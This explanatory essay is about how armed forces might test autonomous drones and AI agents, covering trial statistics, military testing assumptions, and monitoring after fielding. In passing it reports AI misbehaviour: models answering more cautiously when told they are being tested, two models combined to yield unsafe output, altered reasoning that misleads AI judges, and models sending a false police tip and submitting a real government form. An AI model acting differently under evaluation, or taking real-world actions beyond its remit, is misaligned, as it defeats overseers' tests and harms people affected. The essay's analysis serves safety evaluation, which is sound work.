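One argument for trusting the Pentagon to decide when a weapon is ready appeals to its self-interest. Horowitz argued that no one has a stronger interest in weapons that work than the armed forces, since soldiers' lives depend on them. In his view, unreliable or unsafe weapons by definition don't work well. He added that the argument assumes the Pentagon will follow its own rules and the law.

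Self-interest gives armed forces good reason to care about weapons that jam, miss or hit their own troops, but less reason to find every failure of restraint. A drone that wrongly destroys a civilian car poses no immediate danger to its operator, and the attack may be recorded as a success. The Patriot shootdowns also show that an army can trust a weapon too much even when allied aircraft are at risk.

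Even if Anthropic and the Pentagon both accept that current language models are unsuitable, they still need a way to tell when a later model is good enough. An army buying a simpler drone also has to decide how much testing is enough.

### What 3,000 trials can prove

Suppose an army requires that its drone continue an attack past its limits in fewer than one case in 1,000. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

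(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

For a limit of one in 1,000, this gives the 3,000 clean trials mentioned earlier. If the drone fails once, the upper bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the testers would need about 4,700 trials to show the same limit.

Only trials in which the drone could fail in the relevant way count towards the total. If one in ten decisions on an ordinary patrol lies outside the drone's authority, testers would need to record about 30,000 decisions or stage the difficult cases.

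The test can reject good drones. One with a failure rate of one in 10,000, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. A fleet that passes could also still make about one unauthorised attack a day, if it meets 1,000 cases outside its authority daily and its failure rate is just under the limit.

In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) accept that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases and that complete confidence is impossible. They propose five criteria that every system would have to satisfy before full deployment. One is that the system's behaviour matches its commanders' goals and rules, for example that an attack drone respects no-strike zones and ceasefires. A system could meet that criterion if extensive testing produced no violations, but the army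 would still have to decide how many trials count as extensive.

Simulation lets testers run thousands of trials, but they can easily end up repeating nearly the same one. Suppose they build 30 scenes and run each one 100 times. If the drone always does the same thing in a given scene, they have only 30 independent results, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. An enemy also won't choose situations at random from the testers' list.

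### Eight assumptions behind military tests

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO. They found that the practices rest on eight assumptions, one of which is that trials are independent. They also interviewed about a dozen experts, then asked whether each assumption holds for AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps, choose their own sources and tools, and may remember earlier work.

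| What established tests assume | Why AI agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one | Agents can combine their tools into actions that nobody listed |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | Agents decide for themselves which sources to consult |
| The system's connections to other systems stay fixed | New tools, databases and agents can join after certification |
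| Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory can carry over between trials |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Accumulated memory can change behaviour without a new software version |
| The objective stays the same | Agents set intermediate goals and may reorder priorities |
| A component behaves in the full system as it did alone | Agents respond to text that other agents write during the mission |
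| A human can supervise the system | Agents can be hard to understand and may leave little time to intervene |

One of the study's scenarios illustrates the first problem. Software that allocates forces proposes moving a maintenance unit to another area and, an hour before the attack, moving the unit that protects the main attacking force. Both are reassignments, so a tester might put them in the same class and sample only one. If the tester checks only the maintenance unit's move, the test won't show whether the software would expose the main force.

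Memory causes a different problem. In another scenario, software passes a picture of nearby ships from one watch officer to the next, without separating its own earlier guesses from what the sensors detected. The next officer may then rely on a guess that wasn't there when the system passed its test, but nothing prompts a new test because the software version hasn't changed.

Agents that pass tests separately can still be unsafe in combination. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two AI models each complied with a malicious user less than 3% of the time when attacked alone, but the user got unsafe results 43% of the time by combining them. The models were not part of a military system.

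The study excludes narrow rule-based systems and classical machine learning, so it doesn't mean that armies should abandon the tests they already use on simpler weapons. Testers can still learn a great deal from 3,000 varied trials of a drone that compares its position with a fixed map and remembers nothing between flights. The same number of trials would prove less about an agent that chooses the drone's missions.

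Richard and colleagues mostly inferred these problems from how agents work and from public descriptions of the tests. They did not test an agent in military operations, and classified programmes may have solved problems that aren't in the public record.

### The claims that tests can still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods can't support a broad claim such as "this system respects its commander's limits". They think the methods, once mature, could support narrower claims. The main ones concern a bounded mission, correct behaviour at each step, constraints that software enforces, and a known amount of variation between runs.

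With a **bounded mission**, the army claims only that the system is acceptable for one role under stated conditions. Makers of driverless cars do this when they specify on which roads, in what weather and at what speeds a car may drive itself. War is harder to describe in advance, particularly because an enemy will look for conditions the description left out.

Checking each step an agent takes can expose faults that a good final answer hides. For example, an agent might recommend a lawful target after consulting a source it had no permission to use. AI judges can inspect thousands of records, but the judges need testing too. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%.

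**Enforced constraints** use separate software to block any action that breaks a formal rule, much like the prohibitions in Arkin's ethical governor. They suit a ban on attacks west of a river much better than an order to delay enemy reinforcements.

Testers measure **variation between runs** by repeating the same task with the same software, tools and starting memory, and reporting how much the results differ. Jensen and colleagues did a simple version of this by collecting five answers per prompt. An average can hide one reckless run among four very cautious ones.

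An army could combine these into a claim that a tester can check, such as that a particular version of its planning software, with its memory cleared at every change of watch, sent no strike order for a protected site in 3,000 varied trials. The claim would lapse if anyone connected a new tool to the software. It would be much narrower than "safe for military use", but a commander would know what the evidence supported.

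Richard and colleagues did not assess what tests could show about human supervision, because doing so requires experiments with operators. That leaves a large gap for any army whose safety case depends on a person noticing a mistake and stopping the attack.

### Passing the test and behaving differently afterwards

Even a well-designed trial can lead to the wrong conclusion if a system behaves differently when tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. Each model judged every scenario ten times in each of two versions, 12,800 judgments in total. The versions were identical except that one began with "You are tested for alignment with human values".

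That sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3. Every model's average fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's went from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12 of the 20 when it was included.

In the second change, the models mainly gave less weight to the chance of success and to public support. On average, they did not clearly give civilian deaths more weight, so a tester who saw only the lower scores could mistake the change for greater concern for civilians.

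The models may have taken the sentence as a hint about what kind of answer the user wanted, so the experiment doesn't show that they were trying to deceive anyone. The cue was also unusually direct, and a rating in a short questionnaire is very different from a decision in combat. But whatever the cause, if a model is more cautious when it can tell it's being evaluated, 3,000 clean trials measure only its behaviour in evaluations. Chupilkin recommends comparing contexts in which the purpose of the test is obvious with contexts in which it is less obvious.

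A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as an exercise. Anthropic thought Haiku had been producing example content when it sent the police tip, and one of the company's research models submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it. A weapon that mistook a real mission for an exercise could be as dangerous as one that behaved well only in exercises.

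Manufacturers can also tune a system to a test, deliberately or not. If engineers know the 3,000 scenes and adjust the software until it passes them all, the formula no longer applies, because it holds only if nobody has fitted the drone to those trials. Fresh scenes don't fully solve the problem if a company can keep trying. A drone with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 new trials. If the company submits ten versions with the same failure rate, each tested on fresh scenes, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Testers should therefore keep some scenes secret and report how many versions failed before one passed.

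The same caution applies to safeguards. The Tribune reports that Anthropic's new tools for detecting and blocking unwanted actions stopped all the cases in its report. That is a necessary check, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result doesn't show how many unfamiliar workarounds the tools would catch.

### Measuring after fielding

Some evidence can come only from use. Richard and colleagues want armed forces to keep reviewing the decision to field an agent, with monitoring and repeated tests throughout its service. They propose keeping a frozen copy of the version that passed testing. Testers would regularly give that copy a sample of the fielded system's real inputs and compare the results. If the results had diverged, the armed forces could suspend the fielded system or test it again.

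Service records can also include situations that no test designer imagined. An army could first send the drone on unarmed patrols, record what it would have attacked, and arm it only after reviewing the results. The army could then allow attacks in an empty area before considering a town. Staged fielding keeps early mistakes away from civilians, but the army can't learn from unarmed patrols how people will react once the drone starts firing.

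Reviewers find only the kinds of mistakes they check for. Suppose a fleet holds fire 10,000 times in a month and reviewers check 300 of those decisions at random. If they find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, but the fleet could still have wrongly held fire nearly 100 times. To find mistaken attacks, they would need to sample completed attacks separately.

Evidence from the field can also arrive too late. Haiku sent its false tip on July 18, and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on September 28, while reviewing records. The police had treated the tip as spam, so it did little damage. A drone with a fault that went undetected for that long could repeat a wrongful attack many times.

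Monitoring after fielding is therefore a poor substitute for trials beforehand, but it can show when the trial results are no longer valid. Richard and colleagues recommend specifying when evidence expires and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For an armed drone, the evidence could expire on a set date, when a new sensor is fitted or when the drone moves to another theatre. A named officer could then have the authority to ground the fleet until testers have repeated the trials.
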